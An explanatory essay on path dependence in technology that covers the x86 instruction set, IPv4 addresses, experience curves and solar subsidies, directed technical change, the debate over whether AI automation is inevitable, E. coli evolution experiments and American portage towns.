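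Intel's 8086 processor is a similar case in computing. It came out in 1978 with about 29,000 transistors. Its interface with software is its instruction set, the list of basic commands that programs can give it. IBM chose a close relative of the chip for its personal computer in 1981, and programmers then wrote a large amount of software for it. Large processors in the same family now have more than ten billion transistors, over 18 doublings later, and can still run the old commands.

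Very little of the 8086 survives inside Intel's later processors. Since the 1990s, they have broken the traditional commands down into simpler internal operations, which engineers can redesign in each generation. Rival designs with cleaner instruction sets had an advantage in the 1980s and early 1990s, but Intel copied many of their techniques soon enough to keep its position, without asking customers to replace their programs.

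Intel itself failed to replace the instruction set. In 2001 it began selling Itanium, a processor family that used a new instruction set and ran old programs slowly. Its competitor AMD extended the old instruction set to handle larger numbers and more memory, and from 2003 sold processors that ran both old and new programs well. Intel soon adopted AMD's extension. It shipped the last Itanium processors in 2021.

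The 8086's instruction set was much less successful outside the markets where it began. Most phones use Arm processors, because phones needed low power consumption and few buyers expected to run PC programs on them. Over a billion people a year buy a phone, so the installed base of PC software lost much of its influence over computing as a whole, though not over PCs. An early choice can last in its original market while affecting a shrinking share of the technology.

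### Choices that growth uses up

Some early choices fix a quantity, such as the number of available addresses, that growth eventually uses up. Others, such as a railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, have no such limit, because adding trains doesn't use up the gauge.

The internet's 32-bit addresses are the clearest example. Engineers settled on this length in the late 1970s, and IPv4, the version of the internet protocol they published in 1981, allows 2³², or about 4.3 billion, addresses. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, has said he considered the network an experiment, for which this seemed plenty. Mark Lottor's *Internet Growth (1981–1991)* reports 213 host computers in August 1981, a number that would have to double about 24 times to reach 4.3 billion.

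The Internet Systems Consortium found about 1.01 billion hosts in its last survey, in January 2019. The count had doubled 22 times in 37 years, or once every 20 months. The survey missed many machines that share an address, and estimates of all the devices now online are well above ten billion. The central pool of addresses ran out in February 2011, sooner than one would expect from the host count, because organisations had received addresses in large blocks and left many unused.

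IPv4 stayed in use after its addresses ran out in 2011. Engineers had published a replacement, IPv6, with 128-bit addresses, in 1995. But a machine with only an IPv6 address can't communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address, so the first networks to switch had to support both and gained little until others joined them, as Farrell and Saloner would predict. Meanwhile, network address translation, a cheap alternative, let a whole household or company share one IPv4 address. By Google's measurements, roughly half of its users now connect over IPv6, some thirty years after its publication, and the rest still use IPv4.

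The 8086 had a similar limit, since it could address only one megabyte of memory. The cheapest IBM PC of 1981 came with 16 kilobytes, so the limit was six doublings away. But Intel and AMD could add longer memory addresses to later processors while keeping the old commands for old programs. Nobody could lengthen internet addresses this way, because every device along a message's route reads the address from a field of exactly 32 bits. A limit is thus less of a threat to an early choice when the technology's owner can extend it without breaking what people already have.

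Improvements in a technology can also remove the reason for an earlier choice. The start-up Better Place designed its electric cars around batteries that drivers could swap at special stations, because the batteries of the late 2000s were expensive, stored little energy and charged slowly. *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) contrasts Better Place with Tesla, which began with a luxury car and kept developing the battery. Lithium-ion battery costs fell by 90 per cent between 2010 and 2018, and the batteries' range improved. Better Place had raised more than $1 billion, but it sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013.

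Gans and colleagues attribute Better Place's failure partly to its early commitment, which left it unable to benefit from better batteries. This is hard to establish because the company collapsed before much of the improvement had arrived, and its immediate problem was that few people bought the car. Still, a network of swapping stations is valuable mainly while charging is slow, so each improvement in charging reduces its value. Stephenson's gauge, by contrast, didn't depend on a temporary weakness of the locomotive.

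Early programmers often stored years as two digits because memory was expensive and punched cards had only 80 columns. That format could cover only 100 years, however fast the technology grew. Memory became millions of times cheaper, so the original reason disappeared long before 2000, but the files and programs that used two digits remained. The US Department of Commerce estimated that repairing them cost the country about $100 billion. One common repair kept the two digits but had the program read, for example, 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049, which let the old format work for a few more decades.

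Many computers that run Unix or its descendants have stored the time as a signed 32-bit count of seconds since the start of 1970. The count will reach its maximum, 2³¹ − 1, on 19 January 2038. Putting more computers into use increases the number that need fixing without bringing that date closer, but faster processors and cheaper memory have made it easier to use 64 bits instead, which are enough for about 292 billion years. Most new systems already do so, and the machines most at risk are those that people install and forget about, such as controllers inside industrial equipment.

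## What early spending does to a technology's cost curve

People can sometimes influence how fast a rival technology improves. Governments often subsidize purchases of a new technology while it is still expensive, hoping that making more of it will make it cheap. If it does, early spending could speed up later progress, but otherwise the money mostly buys some expensive machines.

### Experience and time

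In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building an aeroplane falls by a constant proportion each time the total number built doubles. Economists call this regularity an experience curve, or Wright's law:

c = c₀ × Z^(−b)

Z is cumulative production, meaning everything made so far, c₀ is the cost when Z is 1, and b determines how steeply the cost falls. If b is 0.32, each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.32), which is 0.8. Ten doublings would cut a product's cost from $1,000 to $107.

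The main alternative is that cost falls with time, whatever anyone produces:

c = c₀ × e^(−at)

This generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If the generalisation is correct, a subsidy increases use of the product but does not change its later cost.

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out that the two laws are "not necessarily incompatible". If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, the cost also falls by about 10.6 per cent a year. Either law works for forecasting if production is expected to keep growing at that pace, but a government that wants to change the pace needs to know which one is true.

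### One extra gigawatt

Suppose the world has made 1 gigawatt (GW) of solar panels, cumulative production doubles every two years, and each doubling cuts the cost of panels by 20 per cent. If a government then pays for an extra 1 GW, cumulative production rises to 2 GW and the cost drops by 20 per cent at once. How long the cost stays lower than it would have been without that purchase depends on what everyone else does.

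Later production might grow in proportion to what already exists, for example because factories reinvest their profits. Cumulative production would then stay at twice what it would otherwise have been, and panels would reach each later cost two years earlier. By the time ten doublings would have cut the cost of a panel from $1,000 to $107 without the early spending, it would be $86 with it.

Other buyers might instead buy exactly what they would have bought anyway. After ten doublings, the world would have made 1,025 GW instead of 1,024, and the cost would be only about 0.03 per cent lower. That would save 3 cents on the $107 panels and put the technology about a day ahead of where it would have been.

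(Even then the subsidy could be worth having. If a gigawatt cost $1 billion at the start, the extra one would cost about $885 million, since the price falls as the factories make it. Over the next ten doublings, later buyers would save about $778 million between them, because they start further down the curve. The money nearly comes back, but the cost curve ends up almost exactly where it would have been.)

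Most real markets probably lie between these cases, because people buy more when prices fall. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) sets out a model by the economist William Nordhaus that includes this feedback. In the model, price equals cost, and a 1 per cent fall in price raises sales by about ε per cent, where ε is a constant elasticity. By our arithmetic, once the effect of a one-off subsidy on cost is small, each further doubling of cumulative production multiplies it by 2^(−(1 − b × ε)). The effect halves with each doubling if sales don't respond to price, and never fades if b × ε equals 1.

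| Elasticity of demand | How much lower the cost is after 10 doublings | After 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.00003% |
| 1.3 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 2.5 | 6% | 1.6% |
| 3.1 | 20% | 20% |

*Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2022) estimates elasticities for solar panels from sales between 2010 and 2015, and most fall between 1.3 and 2.5. If the model is roughly right, the effect of a one-off subsidy would fade more slowly than the government's share of total production, but it would still fade. The model leaves out politics, though. A second government might start its own subsidy because panels had become cheaper, which would make later production depend more on the first subsidy.

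### Why ordinary data can't settle it

The two laws have performed similarly in forecasting comparisons. In a 2013 comparison by Béla Nagy and colleagues, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law produced the best forecasts but Moore's law was "not far behind". According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017), the two usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount, with Wright's law only slightly more accurate.

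Lafond and colleagues explain why it is hard to separate the effect of experience on cost from the effect of time. In most industries production grows exponentially, and cumulative production, the measure of experience, smooths out the ups and downs. The logarithm of experience therefore rises in nearly a straight line over time, which makes statistical estimates of the two effects unstable.

A graph of falling cost against rising production also doesn't show which causes the other. Lower prices attract buyers, which raises production and gives producers more experience. Lafond and colleagues cite a simulation by Peter Thompson in which cost depended only on time and random disturbances. The usual analysis still found an apparent effect of experience, because cheaper products sold more.

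### American factories in the Second World War

To get around both problems, Lafond and colleagues studied American military production between 1940 and 1945, when output rose and fell for reasons that had little to do with price. The armed forces ordered what they needed for the battlefield, and officials cared more about fast delivery than about low cost. Orders rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so experience didn't grow at a steady rate over time.

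Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Output peaked at 400 a month that September and had fallen sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling. This suggests that labour per car depended more on the total number made than on the number made each month. But data from one product can't rule out the passage of time as the cause, so Lafond and colleagues compared hundreds of products whose output changed in different ways over time.

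| Data | Share of the cost reduction due to time | Cost reduction per doubling of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 33% | 14% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 60% | 4% |
| Contract prices, by branch of the War Department | 54% | 7% |

We calculated the last column from the paper's estimates. When Lafond and colleagues ignored time in the labour data, each doubling of experience appeared to cut the labour required by 20 per cent, the same figure Wright had found. They conclude that experience and time mattered about equally, and that a large increase in demand is therefore likely to reduce costs faster.

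The effect of experience on contract prices disappears if each branch of the War Department is given its own time trend, although the data are too sparse to rule out an effect of the original size. The response to experience also varied widely between products, and factories mostly built fixed designs, whereas solar manufacturers keep changing theirs. The time trend is also hard to interpret. In the labour data it is an improvement of about 29 per cent a year, which is so fast that it probably includes some effects of the war effort itself.

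Even so, the wartime result implies that estimating a subsidy's effect directly from an experience curve can overstate it. If half of an apparent 20 per cent cost reduction per doubling comes from the passage of time, experience accounts for only about 11 per cent. At an elasticity of 2.5, the extra gigawatt's effect after ten doublings then falls from 6 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The fall is so large because a weaker experience effect reduces both the subsidy's initial effect and the feedback that sustains it.

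### Did subsidies make solar power cheap?

The one-gigawatt example is close to real history. The world had about 1 GW of solar panels around 2000 and roughly 2,000 GW by the end of 2024, which is eleven doublings. Gregory Nemet's history of solar power follows the technology from American research, through Japanese and German subsidies for buyers, to mass production in China.

Gerarden estimates what would have happened between 2010 and 2015 if no government had subsidised buyers of solar panels. In his model, manufacturers decide whether to spend about $109 million at a time to raise their panels' efficiency, the fraction of sunlight they turn into electricity. A more efficient panel needs less material for the same power, so it costs less to make. A firm gains more from this improvement when the market is larger.

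Without the subsidies, buyers would have installed 51 per cent less solar capacity even if costs had fallen just as they did. If firms had also innovated less because they had fewer customers, buyers would have installed 78 per cent less, and prices would have fallen only about a third as much.

The larger figure, 78 per cent, depends on an assumption that Gerarden calls "somewhat speculative". Improvements in efficiency explain only 3 to 32 per cent of the fall in production costs, and he assumes that subsidies caused the other cost reductions in the same proportion. When he counts only the improvements in efficiency, including innovation raises the estimated benefits of the subsidies by just 4 per cent.

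We also can't use his model to estimate how long the effect lasts. A firm in it never loses an improvement and never gets one without paying, so it can't catch up by waiting. The wartime evidence suggests that some catching up would have happened, since much of the progress came with time. Subsidies probably made solar power cheap sooner, perhaps by many years, but nobody has measured how many.

The benefits also spread well beyond the countries that paid. Gerarden estimates that German subsidies made manufacturers innovate more, and that 86 per cent of the extra solar adoption from that innovation was outside Germany.

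A subsidy can have only a small effect even when costs fall steeply with experience. Bradt finds that when a Californian solar installer's cumulative production rises by 1 per cent, its installation-specific costs fall by 0.7 per cent, and that other firms learn from its experience too. Yet he estimates that the state's subsidy for buyers increased solar adoption by only 4 per cent.

### Sooner or different

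A subsidy that brings cheap solar power forward by five years might make no difference a century later. The philosopher Nick Beckstead distinguishes speeding up development in this way from what he calls trajectory changes, which alter the course of development. A subsidy could change the trajectory if, for instance, it led the world to build its industry around a different kind of energy.

Robin Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that changing the speed of innovation and growth is the "one robust way" to have a big influence on the distant future. He thinks most other changes get undone, but a small lasting gain in an exponentially growing economy grows with it, because each invention helps people make the next one.

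If the world economy grows at 3 per cent a year, an invention that makes it permanently 1 per cent larger puts it about four months ahead. A thousand years later, that 1 per cent would be worth vastly more, but the lead would still be four months. Hanson expects the 1 per cent to stop growing in value when economic growth has to slow, perhaps because civilisation has filled the solar system or run out of things to invent. A world without the invention would then catch up. The world with it would keep only what it had gained or saved in the meantime, including some of the usable energy that goes to waste until people can control it.

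Hanson's argument assumes that later growth builds on the early gain, as in the hopeful version of the gigawatt example. If a rival would soon have made the same invention, the gain lasts only until then, and later growth can't build on it. Speeding up a technology has the advantage that its effect doesn't depend on any particular standard or institution surviving, but the effect can still disappear. It is also of little use to someone who cares about what the future is like rather than when it comes. Hanson observes that most people would rather fight over the character of the future than make roughly the same one arrive earlier.

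### Turning research in another direction

Economists have modeled how a temporary push could permanently change a technology's direction. In the best-known model, from *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012), an economy uses two inputs, clean and dirty, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. Each scientist chooses which one to work on, and each invention builds on earlier inventions of the same kind.

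Scientists work on whichever technology they expect to be more profitable, and three forces determine which one that is. Prices favour the less advanced technology, because its products are scarcer and sell for more. Market size favours the technology that employs more people. Existing knowledge favours the more advanced technology, because the same proportional improvement is worth more there. If the clean and dirty inputs are substitutes, the second and third forces outweigh the first. Since dirty technology starts ahead, every scientist then works on it, and its lead grows.

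A subsidy for clean research can reverse this. Suppose dirty technology is twice as good as clean technology, and whichever one scientists work on improves by 3 per cent a year. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs is 3, so people switch readily as relative prices change, and that machines account for a third of production. Under the formulas of Acemoglu and colleagues, the government must at first make clean inventions a little over two and a half times as profitable as they would otherwise be. It can reduce the subsidy as the gap closes. After 24 years clean technology is ahead, and scientists keep working on it without a subsidy.

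If the government waits ten years to subsidize clean technology, dirty technology improves in the meantime. The subsidy has to last 34 years instead of 24, and at the start it has to make clean inventions nearly four times as profitable. Spending early therefore achieves more per dollar in this case, and its effect doesn't fade when the spending stops.

Redirecting research isn't always enough to protect the environment. In our example, dirty production stops growing in the long run only if the elasticity of substitution is at least 1.5. Between 1 and 1.5, scientists stay with clean technology, but the growing economy keeps using more of the dirty input too, so a temporary subsidy can't prevent an environmental disaster. Below 1, the inputs are complements, meaning each is more useful alongside the other. Scientists then favour whichever technology is behind, so a temporary subsidy doesn't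 affect where they end up working. Acemoglu and colleagues consider strong substitution the most realistic case, at least if people can store and transport renewable energy efficiently.

Effects last so long in the model partly because it assumes that clean and dirty research are separate. Advances in fossil fuels don't help anyone improve renewable energy, so a technology that falls behind stays behind. Acemoglu and colleagues note that their results can still hold when some knowledge is shared between the two. But if engineers could apply most of what they learned from one technology to the other, early subsidies would matter less, because a neglected technology could use those advances to catch up.

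### Air conditioners, cars and solar cells

There is good evidence that prices influence what people invent. In one study that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, innovation made air conditioners cheaper while energy prices were stable, but made them more energy efficient after oil prices jumped. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, review the later research and find "ample evidence" that innovation responds to energy prices.

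This shows that incentives can redirect research, but their influence lasts only if research keeps its new direction after they end. Patents from the car industry provide some evidence that it does. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues followed firms' patents across 80 countries over several decades. Firms facing higher fuel prices, including tax, produced more clean patents (for technologies such as electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars) and fewer dirty ones (for internal combustion engines). What a firm worked on also depended on its own past inventions and on what other firms had learned.

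These findings suggest that a few years of expensive fuel could shift car research for longer than the high prices last. The dependence on history is harder to interpret than the response to prices, for the same reason that Fourie couldn't be sure why some articles kept attracting citations. A firm with many early patents for electric cars may have had engineers who were good at designing them and would have kept producing such patents anyway.

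Early subsidies for solar power may have influenced which technology won, as well as how quickly prices fell. *The Impact of China’s Production Surge on Innovation in the Global Solar* (2020), a report from the American think tank ITIF, argues that Chinese subsidies to manufacturers drove down the price of panels but undermined promising alternative technologies. According to Gerarden's figures, one type of silicon panel made up about 88 per cent of world production between 2010 and 2015. Makers of a new kind of solar cell had to compete with a product that was already cheap and getting cheaper, before they had much experience themselves. With the same support, one of the alternatives might have become cheaper than silicon, but it is also possible that silicon won because it was better and the subsidies only made it win sooner.

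## Which early choices competition erases

If silicon solar cells were always going to beat their rivals, early subsidies changed when cheap solar power arrived but not what the panels were made of. Some writers think technology usually works like this. In their view, competition and physical limits decide what people end up using, and an early choice can only hasten or delay it. This is a form of technological determinism. (The term also covers the claim that a society's technology largely determines what kind of society it is.)

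Robin Hanson argues for a general version of this view on Overcoming Bias, saying that the world pushes most changes back towards an equilibrium. For instance, if a charity persuades a bakery to sell bread at half price, the bakery will soon have to raise its prices or close, and in a few years bread will cost what it would have cost anyway.

Hanson allows for exceptions. A push sometimes tips the world into a different equilibrium, though he thinks few situations are close enough to a tipping point. He finds it more promising to target systems that are easy to change now but will be rigid later, such as a new technology without settled standards. The people who shaped AM radio and fax machines early on had disproportionate influence, but that influence shrank as those systems declined.

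This doesn't show which features competition will reverse. Competition puts strong pressure on a bakery's prices, for example, but hardly any on the colour of its door.

### The Mechanize argument

The boldest recent case for determinism comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*. They work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. Whatever we choose now, they expect people to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way". Their argument has four main premises:

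1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions, which limits the order in which people can make them.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention.
3. Societies with similar problems find similar solutions, because often only one solution is efficient.
4. If a technology offers quick, overwhelming advantages that nothing else can provide, attempts to prevent it fail.

They then argue that AI capable of replacing workers is a technology of this kind. A cleaner with better tools still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it.

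Inventions have prerequisites. A telescope needs lenses, and electric lighting needs electricity. But prerequisites leave more freedom than the essay suggests. If ten inventions form a single chain, people can make them in only one order. If they form two separate chains of five, there are 252 possible orders. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Drago (2025) points out that people can build bigger shields without first building bigger arrows. He co-founded a company that builds AI for individual users, and he wants engineers to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against.

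### Inventions that several people make at once

There is stronger evidence that inventions soon follow their prerequisites. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that scientific discoveries were normally made independently by more than one person, and that the ones made only once needed explaining.

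Kevin Kelly (2010) describes how the psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists of inventions that more than one person had made independently, 1,546 cases in all. The numbers of inventions with two, three or more inventors matched what one would expect if inventors came upon ideas at random. This suggests that individual inventors are largely replaceable.

But a random process also misses some possible inventions. In a model that the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed in 1963, a thousand blindfolded men each reach for one of a thousand apples. On average, nobody reaches for about 368 of the apples, one man reaches for each of another 368, and two or more men reach for each of the remaining 264. Of the apples that anybody reaches for, 42 per cent have more than one claimant. Simultaneous invention can therefore be common even when people overlook many possible inventions.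 Lists like Simonton's can't show how many were overlooked, because they include only inventions that somebody made.

If another thousand men arrive each decade, they pick most of the overlooked apples, leaving about 135 after the second decade and 50 after the third. In this model, an inventor usually brings an idea forward by a decade or two, and rarely by much longer.

*Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Matt Clancy's review of a wide range of innovation research, gives history a larger role than this. Inventors often combine existing ideas, and a thousand components can make about 166 million sets of three. People explore these possibilities haphazardly, and the few ideas that get an early lead tend to keep it. On the other hand, only a small share of the combinations may be useful, inventors can look ahead in a way evolution can't, and people can discover the same regularities of nature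 by many routes. Clancy suspects that major kinds of technology turn up eventually, but that people can have a big influence on their timing, sequence and details.

Early choices may affect how a technology is owned and run more than whether it is invented. The world would have had telephones by about 1880 whoever won the race to the patent office, so their existence depended little on Bell. But his patent helped his company dominate the American market, and its successor, AT&T, ran a private near-monopoly until 1984. In Britain, the Post Office took over almost the whole telephone system in 1912. The two countries' telephone systems therefore had different owners, prices and rules for most of a century.

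Early choices about technical details can also last, even when the invention itself was probably inevitable. In the 1890s an electricity company in Tokyo bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second, while one in Osaka bought American generators that ran at 60. Eastern and western Japan still use different frequencies. When the 2011 earthquake shut down power stations in the east, the converters between the two halves could carry only about 1.2 gigawatts, so the west could do little to help. Many countries would have had alternating current without either purchase, but Japan might not have ended up with two frequencies.

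### The wheel in Mexico

Barnett and colleagues support their third premise with the Spanish conquest of Mexico. When Spaniards and Aztecs met in 1519, they had been apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, money, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues also cite the wheel as something that different civilisations invented independently.

Drago shows that the wheel is a poor example for them. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on small figures, which may have been toys, but did not use carts. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows themselves, and that the Incas, who had llamas, loaded goods on the animals' backs. The case shows that knowing about a device and having goods to move aren't enough to make people adopt it. It doesn't prove that anyone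 missed an obvious improvement, because we don't know how useful carts would have been on mountain paths.

Drago gives other examples. Greeks built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and he says nobody made machines of similar complexity again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders stopped making Roman concrete for well over a thousand years. Many societies never formed states. The Mesoamericans got the wheel from the people who conquered them, not by meeting the same problems as other societies and finding the same solution, so the cars that now fill Mexico City are not good evidence for determinism.

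### Pressure from rivals

The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a better explanation of why technology can seem to have a direction of its own in a 2015 article, *On Technological Determinism*. He calls the mechanism military–economic adaptationism. When groups compete, those that adopt technologies which make them richer or stronger tend to expand, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators. The others have to follow, or they lose influence. Nobody has to want the overall result. Each government may be making a deliberate choice, but if it loses power whenever it chooses differently, the choices will look inevitable from a distance. (Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, returned to the subject in a 2025 interview.)

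Dafoe's mechanism depends on conditions that don't always hold. Competition must be real, the technology must provide an advantage large enough to affect who wins, and rivals must have had time to act on it. He therefore thinks determinism explains large societies over long periods better than it explains a single firm or decade. Historians who study one invention closely will find people making choices, and both they and the determinists can be right.

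Japan fits this account well. Its rulers restricted foreign contact from the 1630s, and in a long internal peace the country used guns much less than it had during its civil wars. These choices lasted for over two centuries because no rival forced a change. American warships arrived in 1853, and by 1905 Japan had built an industrial economy and defeated Russia. Competition forced Japan to give up what made it weak, but it kept much else, including its emperor, language and writing system, which did not stop it from building warships.

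### Replaying evolution

Biologists can test this idea directly by rerunning evolution with bacteria. For *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution* (1995), Michael Travisano, Judith Mongold and colleagues took twelve strains of *E. coli* that shared an ancestor but had evolved separately for 2,000 generations on the sugar glucose. They founded three new populations from each strain and let all 36 evolve for another 1,000 generations on maltose, a different sugar.

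This design separates the effects of adaptation, chance and history. If all the populations change in the same direction, that is evidence of adaptation. Differences among the three populations from a single strain must come from chance, because those populations have the same ancestry and environment. Any larger differences between strains come from history.

At first, the strains differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, because their adaptations to glucose had varied side effects. After 1,000 generations the populations had become similarly fit, and ancestry explained little of the remaining variation. Cell size had much less to do with fitness, and history and chance still influenced it considerably. The effects of history thus fade faster in traits under stronger selection.

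A longer experiment complicates this. In 1988 Richard Lenski, one of Travisano's co-authors, started twelve nearly identical populations of *E. coli* in liquid with a small daily supply of glucose. The liquid also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to eat citrate and grew several times larger. The other eleven didn't, although they had the same citrate available.

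Lenski's group had frozen samples of every population at different times, so they could check whether the population that evolved to eat citrate had simply been lucky. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, restarted that population's evolution from its frozen samples. Citrate eaters evolved again only in populations founded from generation 20,000 or later. Some earlier mutation had apparently made the ability easier to acquire. Selection can't spread a valuable trait that hasn't appeared, and whether it appears can depend on much earlier events.

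The strength of selection mattered even here. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) grew *E. coli* in conditions that made citrate a much more important food, and obtained dozens of citrate-eating strains, some within about a dozen generations. In Lenski's flasks, a bacterium that could eat a little citrate may have gained little from it while glucose remained. The early mutation mattered in those flasks, but it wasn't necessary under stronger and more direct selection.

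### From bacteria to machines

Simple arithmetic shows why traits last when competition selects against them only weakly. Suppose 99 of an industry's 100 equal firms follow a costly safety practice and one abandons it. No firm copies another, and the one that abandoned the practice grows faster than the others by a constant percentage. The numbers are illustrative.

| Extra growth from abandoning the practice | Years until that firm is as large as the other 99 combined |
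|---|---|
| 10% a year | 48 |
| 1% a year | 462 |
| 0.1% a year | About 4,600 |

A practice that costs a tenth as much lasts roughly ten times as long. If the advantage comes with each product generation instead of each year, these durations are measured in generations, which pass sooner in a fast-changing industry. Making an early safety feature cheap therefore helps it survive competition but doesn't guarantee that it stays in use, because managers may drop a cheap practice for no particular reason. Chance likewise affected cell size in the bacteria, along with history.

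Airliners show the same contrast as fitness and cell size. Boeing's 737 and Airbus's A320 compete for the same airlines, which spend a great deal on fuel, so neither company can let its aircraft burn much more than its rival's. The latest versions of both aircraft can use engines from the same family. But pilots have steered the A320 with a small stick at their side since it entered service in 1988, while the 737 still has a traditional control column. Passengers rarely know the difference, and pilots can fly safely with either.

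The comparison with bacteria is limited because companies and governments copy their rivals, while Lenski's populations couldn't learn from one another. With copying, competition can erase differences faster than it does among separate flasks. One successful inventor is also enough to change a whole industry, even if the invention is as unlikely as the ability to eat citrate.

Strong competition can also protect an early choice. When a technology needs compatibility, as railways do, a firm that switches to a better standard alone loses customers to firms that keep the old one. And people set some of the conditions of competition. If a law requires all 100 firms to follow the safety practice, none of them gains by abandoning it, at least until a firm in another country undercuts them.

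The principle therefore fits technologies only if we apply it to what competitors would lose by keeping the early choice, rather than to the importance of the technology as a whole. Electricity transformed industry, but hardly any factory has failed because its supply ran at 50 cycles per second instead of 60.

### Refusing a decisive technology

Barnett and colleagues' fourth premise matters most to people who want to stop a technology rather than change its details. The essay cites British laws against exporting industrial machinery, which did not keep smugglers from taking designs abroad, and American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years.

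They have to explain why nuclear power declined in the United States and why nobody has cloned humans. They argue that nuclear power has good substitutes, so a country loses little by giving it up. Cloning would take decades to bring a competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one human generation. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, since nothing else is nearly as powerful and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread.

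That test gives a mixed result. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but only nine have them today. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. No agreement has led the major powers to disarm, which supports Barnett and colleagues' argument. But political choices seem to have affected how many countries have the weapons and what they do with them.

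Some attempts to control a valuable technology have succeeded for centuries. A commenter on a critical post by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit gives the example of silk. China kept a near-monopoly on making it for at least three centuries after trade along the Silk Road began, apparently with the death penalty for anyone who revealed the method. But silk was a luxury, and a kingdom that couldn't make it could still defend itself.

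Drago accuses Barnett and colleagues of first claiming that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, then narrowing the claim to technologies with decisive advantages. He also calls their position unfalsifiable, because they can say that any technology people have failed to develop must not have been very useful.

Their example of human cloning offers a good answer. Because we already know how long children take to grow up, we can predict that the benefits of cloning will be slow before seeing what governments do. Researchers could similarly estimate another technology's advantage and the quality of its substitutes in advance, then check whether societies adopt it when the advantage is large. Nobody in the exchange has done this systematically, so the premise remains a plausible generalisation from selected cases, and the critics' examples are selected too.

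Drago's favourite example is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported before it could compete. He says it supplies close to half of electricity, when the worldwide share was about a third in 2024, but he is right that early support made a difference. Barnett and colleagues could reply that this support only made cheap solar power arrive sooner. Another of Drago's examples, the Apollo programme, supports their argument better. The United States reached the Moon long before there was an ordinary economic reason to go, and nobody walked there for half a century after 1972.

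The narrower claim still covers AI if machines that replace workers turn out to be far more productive than machines that assist them. Drago hopes to prevent this by giving assistive AI an early lead. Feedback from its many individual customers would help developers improve it quickly. He thinks the chance to do this could pass, because people who have lost their jobs can't pay for tools to help them compete. His plan could work if the two kinds of AI end up close in cost and quality. If full automation is much cheaper, the same competitive pressure that forced Japan to industrialise would probably erase the early lead, unless governments changed what firms gain from automating.

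Kulveit objects that determinists overlook the possibility of better coordination. Humanity isn't very coordinated now, but he thinks it is becoming more so, and a civilisation that could act deliberately could choose among technologies. A single power that ended competition would also remove the pressure Dafoe describes, though the result could be good or bad. One commenter replies that such a change in coordination might take 100 to 500 years, while the problem it is meant to solve is 10 to 50 years away. Belief in inevitability may make coordination harder, because people have little reason to negotiate over something they think they can't change. Dotson (2015) discusses how people come to see certain technologies as unavoidable and the antidemocratic tendency critics see in that belief.

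Even if full automation is inevitable, the route to it may not be. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, compares how countries left the British Empire. The empire was too expensive to last, so America, Canada and India would all have become independent eventually. But Canada did so gradually and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. America's strong protection of free speech still reflects what mattered to people in the 1780s.

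Barnett also thinks timing matters. In a comment on Kulveit's post, he says that faster AI development could save billions of lives through medical breakthroughs, and that a pause wouldn't meaningfully reduce the chance of AI systems taking power by force. Another commenter thinks a delay of even one generation could change crucial details, because developers would better understand what they were building. The two could agree that advanced AI will arrive and still disagree about whether to slow it down, since that depends on what people would do with the extra time.

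## Cities and institutions whose original cause disappeared

If competition erases choices that are no longer useful, a town should shrink once people no longer need what first drew them there. Towns are a good long-run test of this because their sites stay fixed while nearly everything around them changes. The United States grew from about 4 million people in 1790 to 281 million in 2000, a little over six doublings. Over that period, incomes rose many times over, and railways and then roads took most of the traffic that had gone by river.

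### Towns beside the rapids

*Portage and Path Dependence* (Bleakley and Lin, 2012) studies American towns that grew up where boats had to stop. Portage means carrying a boat or its cargo overland past an obstacle such as rapids. Many rivers in the South and Mid-Atlantic have their last rapids where they cross the fall line, the boundary between the upland and the coastal plain. On the James River, tobacco growers sent their crop downstream in small boats, ocean-going ships came up to meet them, and the place where they traded became Richmond.

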